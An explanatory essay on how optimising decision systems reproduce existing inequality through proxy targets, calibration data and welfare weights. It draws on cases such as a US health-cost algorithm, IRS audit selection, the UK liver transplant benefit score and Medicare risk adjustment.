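# Fairness as an optimisation objective, and how optimisers reproduce existing inequality

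## What an optimising decision system is and how inequality gets into it

An optimising decision system is a procedure, usually a computer program, that compares the decisions open to an organisation and selects the one that scores best on a stated measure. Banks use such systems to decide whom to lend to, health services to divide money between regions, governments to choose between policies, and courts to help decide whom to release before trial. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges can consult a risk score when making pretrial release decisions.

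For a long time engineers judged these systems mainly by their accuracy. But a system can do well on average and still treat one group badly. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a credit model that raises a lender's total profit while turning away creditworthy minority applicants, because the records it relies on reflect earlier discrimination. Research on algorithmic fairness grew out of such cases. Much of it tries to build fairness into the mathematics of these systems, alongside or instead of profit or accuracy.

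### The parts of the system

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) breaks an optimisation into decisions, objectives and constraints. A decision is whatever the organisation can set, such as the size of a fine or the list of people who get a place. An objective is the quantity that the optimiser makes as large or as small as possible. A constraint is a condition that every permitted solution must meet, even if meeting it gives a worse value for the objective.

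Somebody has to choose all of these before any computing starts, and the choices matter. For example, the list of possible decisions in models for pre-trial release usually consists of releasing a defendant, setting bail and detaining them. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that a court could also send text reminders of the hearing, or pay for transport and childcare. The system cannot select an option that is missing from its list, however good that option is.

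The same value can also be either an objective or a constraint. Laufer and colleagues imagine a city that wants bus service in poor districts without overspending. It can contract with private firms, which maximise profit subject to a promised level of access, or it can run the buses itself and maximise access subject to a budget. Both options take access and cost into account, but the access constraint gives the firms no reason to exceed the promised level, so they will tend to provide only that, while the public agency has a reason to keep extending the network until it has spent its budget.

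Many objectives depend on something nobody knows at the moment of decision. A lender, for example, cannot know whether an applicant will repay, so it estimates this with a model. It chooses a *target variable*, the recorded quantity the model will predict, and fits the model's parameters to past records, called *calibration data*. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes how fitting a model to records of people's known characteristics X and outcomes Y produces a function f, which gives each new applicant a prediction Ŷ = f(X), and how a decision rule then turns predictions into decisions. The simplest rule accepts everyone whose prediction is above a threshold.

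There are often two optimisations, one inside the other. The inner one fits the model by searching for the parameters with the smallest error, just as a line of best fit has the slope and intercept that minimise the squared distances to the points. The parameters count as best if they match the records most closely, whatever the records contain.

The target is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about. An employer that wants to find good employees, for example, has no direct record of who is good. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) considers an employer that uses "rarely late" instead. Suppose people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, and poorer staff live further from work and depend on worse transport. People with an immigrant background will then tend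 to be late more often, so the proxy puts them at a disadvantage even if they do the job better than their colleagues.

### Ranking people, dividing a budget, designing a policy

Using these systems to rank people has drawn most of the criticism. For *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed 387 documents, found 47 systems that predict a person's future in order to make a decision about that person, and examined eight closely. One, used by the US lender Upstart, predicts repayment or future salary as a proxy for creditworthiness, to help decide whether to offer a loan and at what rate. Another, used by Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, predicts a foster placement or repeated referrals within two years as a proxy for child maltreatment, to help decide whether to investigate a family.

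A formula for dividing a budget has the same parts. NHS England's *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations* (2025) describes how England's health service shares out money between regional bodies. For general hospital care, analysts took everyone registered with a family doctor in April 2018, calculated the cost of each person's hospital stays, outpatient appointments and emergency visits in 2018/19, and looked for the characteristics that best predicted those costs. Earlier diagnoses and age mattered most. The resulting weights turn each region's population into a "weighted population", and the region's target allocation depends on its share of the national weighted total. The optimisation step is fitting the model, which finds the weights that come closest to reproducing past spending. Each region's actual payment starts from its previous year's allocation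 and grows at a rate that depends on how far the region is from its target.

Under the UK government's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), officials designing a policy estimate the social value of each option and select the one that offers the best value for money. Social value includes health, security, the environment, justice and the distribution of benefits as well as cash. An official comparing a bypass with a bus lane therefore has to decide how much an hour of a person's time is worth, and whether it is worth the same for everyone.

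### Three routes for existing inequality

The *baseline* is the distribution of goods, burdens and outcomes that exists before the system acts. It can enter the system's decisions through the target, the calibration data and the welfare weights.

The target brings existing inequality into the system when it is a proxy that understates the real quantity more for one group than for another. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) calls this problem "label bias", as when arrests stand in for crime or medical spending for medical need. The best-known case is a US program that ranked patients by expected health costs.

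Calibration data can bring inequality into a system even when the target is sensible, as repayment is for a lender. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) describes how a lender has thorough records of the people who got loans but little or nothing on the people it refused, so its old refusals shape the new model. A British medical school had a cruder version of this problem in the 1980s, when it fitted an admissions program to its own earlier files. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors had done before.

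A *welfare weight* is how much one person's gain counts relative to another's in a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's outcomes into one number. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, 2021) proposes using such a function as the objective. Weights can bring existing inequality into a system even when it makes no predictions. Suppose planners value an hour saved on the road at whatever the drivers would pay for it. Richer drivers can pay more, so their hours count for more, and new roads tend to go to richer districts. Giving everyone equal weight is also a choice. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the usual measures of accuracy count a wrongly refused loan as the same harm whether the applicant wanted it for a degree or for a holiday home.

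### Groups A and B

An invented example shows how much the choice of target alone can affect who is selected. A health programme has 100 places and 1,000 candidates, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. Need is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups, with five people per point of need in each. The programme has no direct measure of need, so it ranks people by recorded cost, which is 100 times need in A and 90 times need in B.

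If the programme could rank by need, it would take everyone above 90, which is 50 people from each group. Ranking by cost, it takes everyone above some cost c. A member of A clears that bar with need above c/100, and a member of B only with need above c/90. The places run out when

5 × (100 − c/100) + 5 × (100 − c/90) = 100,

which gives a c of about 8,526. The need cut-off is then about 85 in A and 95 in B, and the places go 74 to A and 26 to B. A spending gap of 10% has become a gap in places of almost three to one.

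The reason is that selection happens at the top of the range. The two cut-offs lie about nine and a half points apart, which is little against a scale of 100 but nearly the whole of the stretch from 90 to 100 where the places should have gone. Some 24 people in B with needs between 90 and 95 lose their places to 24 people in A with needs between 85 and 90. How bad it gets depends on how scarce the places are:

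| Places available | To A | To B | Need cut-off in A | Need cut-off in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 100 | 74 | 26 | 85 | 95 |
| 500 | 263 | 237 | 47 | 53 |

With 50 places, group B gets none, although its neediest members are exactly as ill as group A's. The distortion nearly vanishes with 500 places. The number of places is also a policy decision, although it is usually fixed in the optimisation. Liu and colleagues note that adding resources might serve a programme's goals better than making marginal changes to who receives them.

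Every prediction in this example is correct. A model that predicted each patient's cost exactly would allocate the places in the same way, so greater accuracy would not improve the allocation.

### Wrong records, and right records of an unequal world

B's costs might run 10% low because its members get a tenth of their care at charity clinics that send no bills. In that case the records understate what their care cost, and adding the missing bills would bring both groups to 100 per point of need and return the split to 50–50. B's costs might instead be low because its members live further from a hospital and get less treatment for the same illness. An audit would then find no error in the records, and the split could be corrected only by choosing a different target or deliberately adjusting this one.

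Mitchell and colleagues similarly distinguish two meanings of the loosely used word "bias". Statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, caused by unrepresentative samples or faulty measurement. Societal bias remains even when the data are accurate, because the world they describe is objectionable. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* illustrates both with redlining, the American practice of denying mortgages to Black neighbourhoods. The effect of redlining on where people live is societal bias. If the records also misstate where they live, because some groups report less completely, that is statistical bias. Many writers who complain that algorithms "reproduce bias" mean the societal kind, and *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) notes that their complaint can apply to a perfectly accurate reproduction of existing social patterns.

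Better measurement can, in principle, remove statistical bias. Mitchell and colleagues say that societal bias may require different ways of collecting data, or may have no technical solution. Whether accurate data helps or harms a disadvantaged group depends largely on what the system allocates. If B's members are sicker because their housing is damp, an accurate record of their illness leads a health programme to direct more help to them. But if damp housing and illness have also made them miss loan payments, an accurate record of this makes a lender less likely to lend to them.

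The English formula for allocating health funding tries to correct for records that are accurate but reflect unequal access to care. Its statistical models include the local supply of care, such as travel time to hospital, because people with a hospital nearby use it more. When analysts calculate the allocations, they set those supply variables to the national average everywhere, so that a district does not lose money for having had few services to use. NHS England acknowledges that past use may still not reflect unmet need, and it gives a separate adjustment, based on avoidable deaths, 10.2% of the weight in the core formula, 15% in primary care and 5% in specialised services. The expert committee behind the formula could not determine from evidence how large those shares should be, so they are a judgement.

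### Why fairness is harder to write down than cost or speed

People can usually settle a disagreement about cost or speed by measuring it in pounds or minutes, but fairness has no such unit. In the example of groups A and B, ranking by need and giving each group equal places led to the same 50–50 split only because of the numbers chosen. If need in B instead runs from 20 to 100, still with 500 people, ranking by need gives about 44 places to A and 56 to B. Giving each group equal places would then mean turning away people in B who are needier than some of those admitted from A. Both rules could be called fair, and researchers have formalised many more. Baumann argues that choosing among them means judging what kind of inequality is acceptable in the case at hand.

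People also disagree about which differences between people should count. The English formula allocates more money for illness and age but not for the capacity of the local hospital, and few would object to that. Credit is more difficult, because income is an obvious thing for a lender to ask about, yet some groups have a much harder time getting well-paid work. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, concludes that there is often no truly neutral way to allocate scarce resources, only trade-offs between different people's needs. The purpose of the system matters too. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, describe a credit algorithm that would pass a test of equal treatment but still do harm, because it spreads sub-prime loans, the expensive kind for risky borrowers, evenly across groups.

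Fairness also depends partly on procedure, which a formula over outcomes does not measure. The Dutch state used an algorithm to look for welfare fraud and, according to Wang and colleagues, wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many on the basis of incorrect data and with no way to contest the decision. Equalising the rate of false accusations between groups would not have given any of those parents a hearing. A model can also work unfairly even when its results are equal. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one characteristic and penalises it on another. The two effects cancel in the totals, but individuals still face different rules.

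Specifying fairness therefore starts with choosing a target and checking the calibration data. It then requires choosing a fairness criterion or a welfare function, with its weights, and establishing who may set them and what the law permits. The next steps are to solve the problem, test the solution on real cases, and decide whether to deploy the system.

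## Choosing what the system should predict or maximise

An organisation can start by writing down its real goal in a sentence that doesn't mention data, such as "give extra nursing to the patients it will help most". It then lists what it could measure, such as next year's medical spending, emergency admissions, or the number of illnesses on a patient's record. For each measure, it asks how the measure differs from the goal and whether the gap is larger for some groups than for others. Lastly, it trains a model to predict each measure and compares the people each model selects.

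As the example of groups A and B showed, that comparison has to use the number of places that really exist. To tell which candidate comes closer to the real goal, the organisation also needs independent evidence about that goal, such as laboratory results or audits of people chosen at random.

### Medical spending as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools.

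The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. In the health system studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were put forward for the programme automatically, and doctors were prompted to consider it for those above the 55th. Spending was a defensible target because part of the programme's purpose is to save money, insurance claims record costs well, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used tools by how accurately they predicted cost.

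Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Yet the software predicted spending about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions only against spending, the recorded target, would have revealed almost no problem. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

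The disparity arises because the health system spends $1,801 less a year, on average, on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. This gap is not visible in the overall averages, because Black patients in the sample were sicker and so cost more, $8,442 against $7,540 for White patients. Black patients also had less surgery and specialist treatment, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic or taking time off work, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

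### Where the figure of 46.5% comes from

The study's best-known result is that the Black share of the patients put forward automatically would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that kept the original scores and did not change what the software predicts. Many accounts wrongly say that the rise would come from replacing cost with need. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, for instance, attributes it to replacing the proxy. The mistake is easy to make because the study's abstract gives the two percentages just before it explains that the software predicts costs rather than illness.

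Obermeyer and colleagues took a White patient just above the 97th percentile and a Black patient just below it. They swapped the two if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In effect, the swaps lower the cut-off for Black patients and raise it for White patients, using each patient's race and actual health. The simulation measures the size of the disparity, but a new model would not have a patient's race or actual health when it made its predictions.

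To find out what a different target would do, the researchers trained three models of their own in the same way, again without race, and tested them on a held-back third of the data. The table gives the share of each total accounted for by the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Target of the model | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
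|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The fair comparison is between 14.1% and 26.7%, since those two models differ only in their target. Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the group, which is a large effect, though less than half the size of the famous one in percentage points. If the programme aims to find expensive patients, the chronic-conditions model does worse, because the people it selected accounted for 12.1% of all spending instead of 16.5%. But these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and the two models performed almost equally on avoidable costs.

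Doctors made the final decision about most patients, but their choices did very little to correct the scores for how sick patients were. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The simulated share would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked those among them with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by the foundation that funded the research, correctly reports this result separately from the patient-swapping simulation. In 2019 the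 researchers and the company planned to put better health measures into a future version of the software.

Later researchers have used the case to develop more general methods. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tests AEquity, a method that identified the least biased of the same three targets from a sample of only 1,024 patients. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* examines which risk factors a model should include when its target is biased. Adding information to such a model can make it worse. Suppose the model already has a good measure of illness. Adding each patient's district will improve its predictions of cost, because some districts get less treatment, but it will also give equally ill patients different scores.

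A count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so people who rarely see a doctor will look healthier than they are. The count is probably still a better target than spending here, but it needs the same check against laboratory results.

### Which unpaid tax to look for

A target can also be accurate but leave out part of the goal. Audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) are a well-measured example. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014, some 780,000 of which the IRS had audited in the ordinary way. It also used nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 of taxpayers the IRS had picked at random for research.

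The IRS does not record race, so the researchers used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. Weighting each return by the probability that the taxpayer was Black or non-Black gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Fitting a straight line of audits against the probability that the taxpayer was Black gave a gap of 1.34 points. When they checked both methods against North Carolina voter records, in which people state their own race, the first understated the gap and the second overstated it. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates, which means the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

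About 70% of the gap came from a difference in audit rates between Black and other claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes that depends on their earnings and number of children. By the lower of the two estimates, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Only about a fifth of the gap arose because the IRS audits EITC claimants more often than other taxpayers and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. Computers selected most of the claimants' returns for audit without manual review and without using race. Among claimants who had underreported their tax by similar amounts, Black claimants were still audited more often.

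The random audits show what an auditor would find on any kind of return, including kinds the IRS seldom examines, so Elzayn and colleagues could use them to test other explanations. They ranked the randomly audited claimants by different targets and simulated audits of the top 1.45%, the actual audit rate for claimants. For each target, they ranked people once by the true amount, which no tax authority could know in advance, and once by a model's prediction of it.

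| What the selection maximises | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed credits, true amount | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| All underreported tax, true amount | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

The IRS keeps the details of how it selects people for audit confidential, but public documents describe its main programme for auditing credit claimants as a search for people who do not qualify. The model that predicted overclaimed credits also closely reproduced the real gap.

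Targeting the largest credit errors raises the audit rate for Black claimants. The size of the credit depends largely on the children claimed, and 80% of the returns with the largest overclaimed credits included a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. These errors are more common among Black claimants, at about 27% compared with 16% for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues did not investigate why, but they point to lower marriage rates combined with a rule that stops people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help to support the child.

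Counting all underreported tax reverses the racial gap because the tax evaded on hidden income can exceed the maximum credit. The EITC paid at most $6,143 in 2014, and some claimants hide so much business income that they look poor enough to qualify. Suppose one person wrongly claims two children and gains $5,000 in credits. Another hides a large business income, which brings in $3,000 in credits and saves $15,000 in ordinary tax. A search for overclaimed credits would rank the first person higher, by $5,000 to $3,000, while a search for all underreported tax would rank the second higher, by $18,000 to $5,000. The people hiding the most business income are disproportionately non-Black. About 0.21% of non-Black claimants were in the top 1% of such cases, compared with 0.05% of Black claimants.

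The target explains only part of the gap. Selecting by the true amount of overclaimed credits would produce a gap of about 1.1 percentage points, but the real gap was close to 2. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that prediction errors widen the gap. Birth records, which the IRS uses to check family relationships, more often lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

### What the broader tax target would cost

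The IRS had reasons for concentrating on credits. Officials estimate that around a quarter of EITC payments are improper, and the high audit rate for claimants goes back to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit in return for stricter enforcement. Audits of credits are also cheap because the IRS can do nearly all of them by post. Auditing a claimant costs $369.70 on average if they have substantial business income and $23.09 if they don't.

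Selecting claimants for audit by predicted total underreported tax, instead of predicted credit errors, would raise the share of audited claimants with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. The average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33, but it would find about $4,200 more in underreported tax. The extra revenue would far exceed the extra cost, even though the IRS would not collect every dollar it identified. The practical obstacle is a shortage of examiners who can check business accounts, and Elzayn and colleagues expect that the IRS would have to audit fewer claimants, at least at first. When they kept the share of audits that go to business returns at its existing level, the racial gap was larger than when selection by total tax was unrestricted, but still smaller than the actual gap.

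Neither target includes the effect of an audit on the person audited. The IRS usually freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund until the audit ends, and people who don't answer the audit letter generally lose the credit, even if they were entitled to it. To account for this, an agency could subtract an amount from the target for each audit of someone who turns out to owe nothing.

Elzayn and colleagues report a modest later change. The IRS announced that it would study whether it could audit business deductions by post, which would make the broader target cheaper to pursue. The researchers note that Congress does not require the agency to prioritise credit errors over other unpaid tax.

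After choosing which unpaid tax to look for, an agency must decide whether to predict the chance of underpayment (classification) or its amount (regression). Suppose one taxpayer has a 90% chance of owing $1,000 and another has a 30% chance of owing $20,000. Classification ranks the first taxpayer higher, but regression ranks the second higher because the expected amounts are $900 and $6,000. Predicting the amount therefore tends to move audits towards people with more income to hide. A separate 2022 paper by Black, Elzayn and colleagues examined this effect on different income groups. Among EITC claimants, however, Elzayn and colleagues found no sign that this choice caused the racial gap. That makes sense when the target is overclaimed credits, because credits are capped and so a few very large amounts are unlikely to change the ranking much.

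### Need, risk and expected benefit

The care management programme also assumed that the sickest patients gain the most from extra nursing, and a better measure of illness would not remove that assumption. Need is how badly off someone is now. Risk is the chance that something bad will happen to them without help. Expected benefit is the difference between the outcome expected with help and the outcome expected without it. A very ill patient who is almost certain to die soon from a disease that nursing cannot affect would rank near the top by need or risk, but near the bottom by expected benefit.

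Benefit is the hardest of these to estimate because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help. Researchers must compare similar people who did and did not get it, preferably after assigning the help at random. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for a charity's cash transfers in Kenya, using machine learning to predict from household characteristics both how poor a household was and how much the money would change its circumstances. Most anti-poverty programmes try to find the poorest. Haushofer and colleagues conclude that selecting on poverty alone was unattractive under standard measures of social welfare unless the planner had extremely redistributive preferences.

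What counts as extreme depends on the gap in benefits. If the poorest household would gain a third as much from a transfer as a slightly less poor one, a planner should choose the poorest only if each unit of its gain counts more than three times as much as a unit of the other's. Some people would accept that, and others would say the poorest have a claim to help whatever they do with it.

People's ability to benefit often depends on advantages they already have, so maximising benefit can reproduce existing inequality. A household with a market stall may use cash to buy stock and earn more income, while a household caring for a sick relative spends it on food. A system that maximises measured gains in income would pass over the second household. The ranking might change if the programme measured hunger instead, so the choice of outcome matters as much as the choice between need and benefit.

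### The UK liver transplant score

Britain's system for allocating donated livers has moved from prioritising need to prioritising benefit. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the earlier system, in which the health service offered a liver to a transplant centre in the donor's region and the centre ranked its patients by estimated need. Since 2018 a national scheme has ranked most patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival with the particular liver on offer minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. It expected the change to increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths among people waiting, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

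An example with three invented patients shows how much the choice of target matters. For simplicity, it assumes that none of them would survive five years without a transplant.

| Patient | Years of life without a transplant | Years with one, counting only the first five | Gain within five years | Years with one, over a lifetime | Lifetime gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, aged 50 and the most ill | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
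| Q, aged 65 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 12 | 10.5 |
| R, aged 30 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 35 | 32 |

Ranking by need gives the liver to P, who will die soonest without it. Ranking by survival after the operation gives it to R. The benefit score gives it to Q, because the score counts at most five years after the transplant and R's remaining thirty years add nothing. Younger patients who can survive longer on the waiting list therefore tend to score below older patients, even when the younger patients have far more life to gain.

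After the new scheme began, fewer people died waiting, but the allocation of livers shifted from younger patients to older ones. In April 2025 seven patient organisations criticised the age weighting in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint submission to an official review. They explain that the designers used a five-year limit because they lacked longer-term data, and argue that the limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. They also quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia and others, which found that some older patients, even ones not ill enough to join the UK waiting list, had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease.

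In their submission, the charities also point out that the score counts survival but not patients' quality of life while they wait. One patient, who got a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, was too ill to work by the second year. The charities want quality of life to count, although they accept that it is difficult to compare between diseases. Their other complaint is that patients cannot tell how much weight each medical characteristic has in the calculation.

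The British Liver Trust describes the review's purpose as deciding whether to keep or change the scheme. PSC Support, a charity for people with the liver disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, has since endorsed the review committee's recommendations that address these patients' disadvantage. NHS Blood and Transplant had already updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, but updating them does not lengthen the period over which the score counts survival.

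Lengthening that period would help younger patients, and the scheme now has more years of data to support it, but predictions over twenty or thirty years would still be much less certain than predictions over five. A lifetime horizon would also give Q only a third of R's score, and many patients in their sixties would have little chance of a transplant. A ten-year horizon would fall in between. More data can improve the survival estimates at each horizon, but choosing the horizon also means deciding how much the later years of a young patient's life should count against the next few years of an older one's.

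## Checking what the calibration data carry over

Once an organisation has chosen a target, it needs to check the past records it will use to fit the model. A model that matches those records closely will also reproduce any gap between groups in them, so it can be very accurate and still carry an old disadvantage into new decisions.

In the example of groups A and B, a person with a need of 80 costs 8,000 in A and 7,200 in B. Suppose a health service uses these records to decide how much to pay a clinic for each patient. If its formula includes need but not group, and the groups are the same size, the best-fitting payment for this level of need is the average, 7,600. That is 400 less than the clinic spends on the patient in A and 400 more than it spends on the one in B. Adding group to the formula removes both errors and cuts the payment for the patient in B by 400.

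If B's costs are low because its members live where wages and rents are lower, 7,200 may buy the same care. If B's members get less treatment for the same illness, the more accurate formula gives clinics just enough money to keep providing less, and even 7,600 would be too little to match A's treatment. A test of accuracy cannot distinguish these cases, because both produce the same records.

### Medicare's payment formula

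Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, uses a formula of this kind. In 2024, private insurers covered nearly 33 million of its members through a scheme called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member, whatever care the member uses. If the sum were the same for everyone, insurers would profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, therefore uses risk adjustment, paying more for people it expects to cost more.

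*A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes how the formula works. CMS fits a linear regression to data from people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each treatment separately. The regression predicts a year's spending from age, sex and the previous year's diagnoses, which are grouped into 115 categories. It does not use race. It gives each category a weight, and a member's weights add up to a risk score, which is 1.0 for the average person. CMS multiplies the score by a base amount, which was $12,963 in 2024.

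McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment*, compared these predictions with actual spending in traditional Medicare, and McNulty (2023) gives the details in *Adding Social Factors to Risk Adjustment Not Enough to Reach Health Equity*. Among people of the same age and sex, with the same diagnoses and in the same county, Medicare spent $574 less a year on Black beneficiaries than on White ones, and $1,462 less on Hispanic beneficiaries. A formula without race averages over these differences, so it overpredicts spending by $376 for Black beneficiaries and $1,264 for Hispanic ones, and underpredicts it by $198 for White ones. Adding race would make the formula more accurate, but would also remove the extra payments for Black and Hispanic beneficiaries that result from the overprediction.

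Lower need probably does not explain the lower spending. In surveys, Black and Hispanic beneficiaries reported worse general health, worse mental health and more difficulty with daily activities than White beneficiaries. McWilliams and colleagues argue that the purpose of risk adjustment is to serve the social goals of a payment system, and that predicting spending accurately is only a means to that end. They say payments should exceed past spending where care has fallen short.

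The weak point in this argument is that an insurer can keep the extra money. An insurer has reason to compete for a Hispanic member who brings in $1,264 more than traditional Medicare would spend, and it might do so by offering better care, but nothing obliges it to. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) note in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* that disparities in access and use persist in Medicare Advantage even though the formula already overpays for most minority groups.

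Adding social information to a spending formula can also backfire. Former CMS officials proposed basing payments to insurers partly on members' social circumstances, which are harder to exaggerate than diagnoses. *How a Medicare Payment Fix Could Worsen Disparities*, from Tradeoffs, reports that Medicare spent $85 less on people without a high school diploma than on better-educated people in the same county, and $68 less for every 30-point increase on an index of neighbourhood deprivation. A formula fitted to those records would pay slightly less for poorer people.

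Bergquist, Layton and colleagues (2019), in *Data transformations to improve the performance of health plan payment methods*, tried this on the records of 1.5 million Medicare beneficiaries. People in lower-income neighbourhoods got $162 less care than people in richer ones, after adjusting for health. A standard formula paid $10,055 a year for the lower-income group, while Medicare spent $9,928. When the researchers added an indicator for living in a lower-income neighbourhood, the payment fell to exactly what Medicare spent.

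A sufficiently accurate formula can reproduce the gap without any social information. Shenfeld and colleagues built a machine-learning model called Franklin from the same inputs that CMS uses, but with nearly all diagnosis codes instead of 115 categories. It explained 44% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, compared with 15% for the CMS formula. Franklin put 15.8% of Black and 22.9% of Hispanic beneficiaries in the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs, compared with 10.1% and 12.2% under the CMS formula. The percentages actually in the lowest-cost tenth were 16.0% and 23.1%. Franklin was therefore accurate about spending, and using it to set payments could move money away from both groups.

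A more accurate model would still reduce overpayments to insurers. By one official estimate, the government overpaid them by $38 billion in 2024 because they enrolled people who cost less than the formula predicts. Shenfeld and colleagues say that fairness concerns need attention before anyone uses Franklin.

### Paying more than past spending

One remedy is to change the records before fitting the formula. Bergquist and colleagues raised the recorded spending of everyone in the lower-income neighbourhoods by 10%, or nearly $1,000 each, and refitted the formula with total payments held constant. The average payment for these people rose by only $25. The formula had no variable for neighbourhood, so it could raise their payments only through characteristics more common in poorer areas, such as particular illnesses.

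Combining the changed records with a neighbourhood indicator raised the payment for the lower-income group to $10,922. The payment for richer neighbourhoods stayed at about what Medicare already spent there, so the average payment rose by about 6%. If the excess were taken back equally from everyone, the lower-income group would receive about $10,330, only about $270 more than under the original formula.

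A second remedy, constrained regression, leaves the records alone and adds a condition to the fitting. With Y for a person's recorded spending and Ŷ for the payment, it chooses the weights that

minimise Σ(Y − Ŷ)², subject to: average Ŷ in the group = T.

Whether a group benefits depends on the target T. In *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, Zink and Rose (2019) describe a version in which T is the group's average recorded spending. This version suits people with mental illness, for whom payment formulas tend to give insurers less than they spend. It would harm group B, whose low recorded spending is the problem here. Zink and Rose acknowledge that their fairness measures rely on the records being unbiased.

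For an underserved group, then, T has to come from another source. Reitsma and colleagues fitted a model only to White beneficiaries and used it to estimate what other beneficiaries would have spent with the same access to care. The resulting targets added $518 a year to the payment for each Black beneficiary, $513 for each Hispanic one, $604 for each Asian or Pacific Islander one, and $300 for each American Indian or Alaska Native one. The last group was the only minority group in the study for which the existing formula paid less than recorded spending; the shortfall was $448.

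The researchers reached these targets in two ways. Constrained regression raised the payments for illnesses that are more common in the minority groups, regardless of who has them. Postprocessing kept the original formula and added a flat sum for each member of a minority group, paid for by a flat deduction for White members. Constrained regression generally sent more money to people in deprived counties, including White people.

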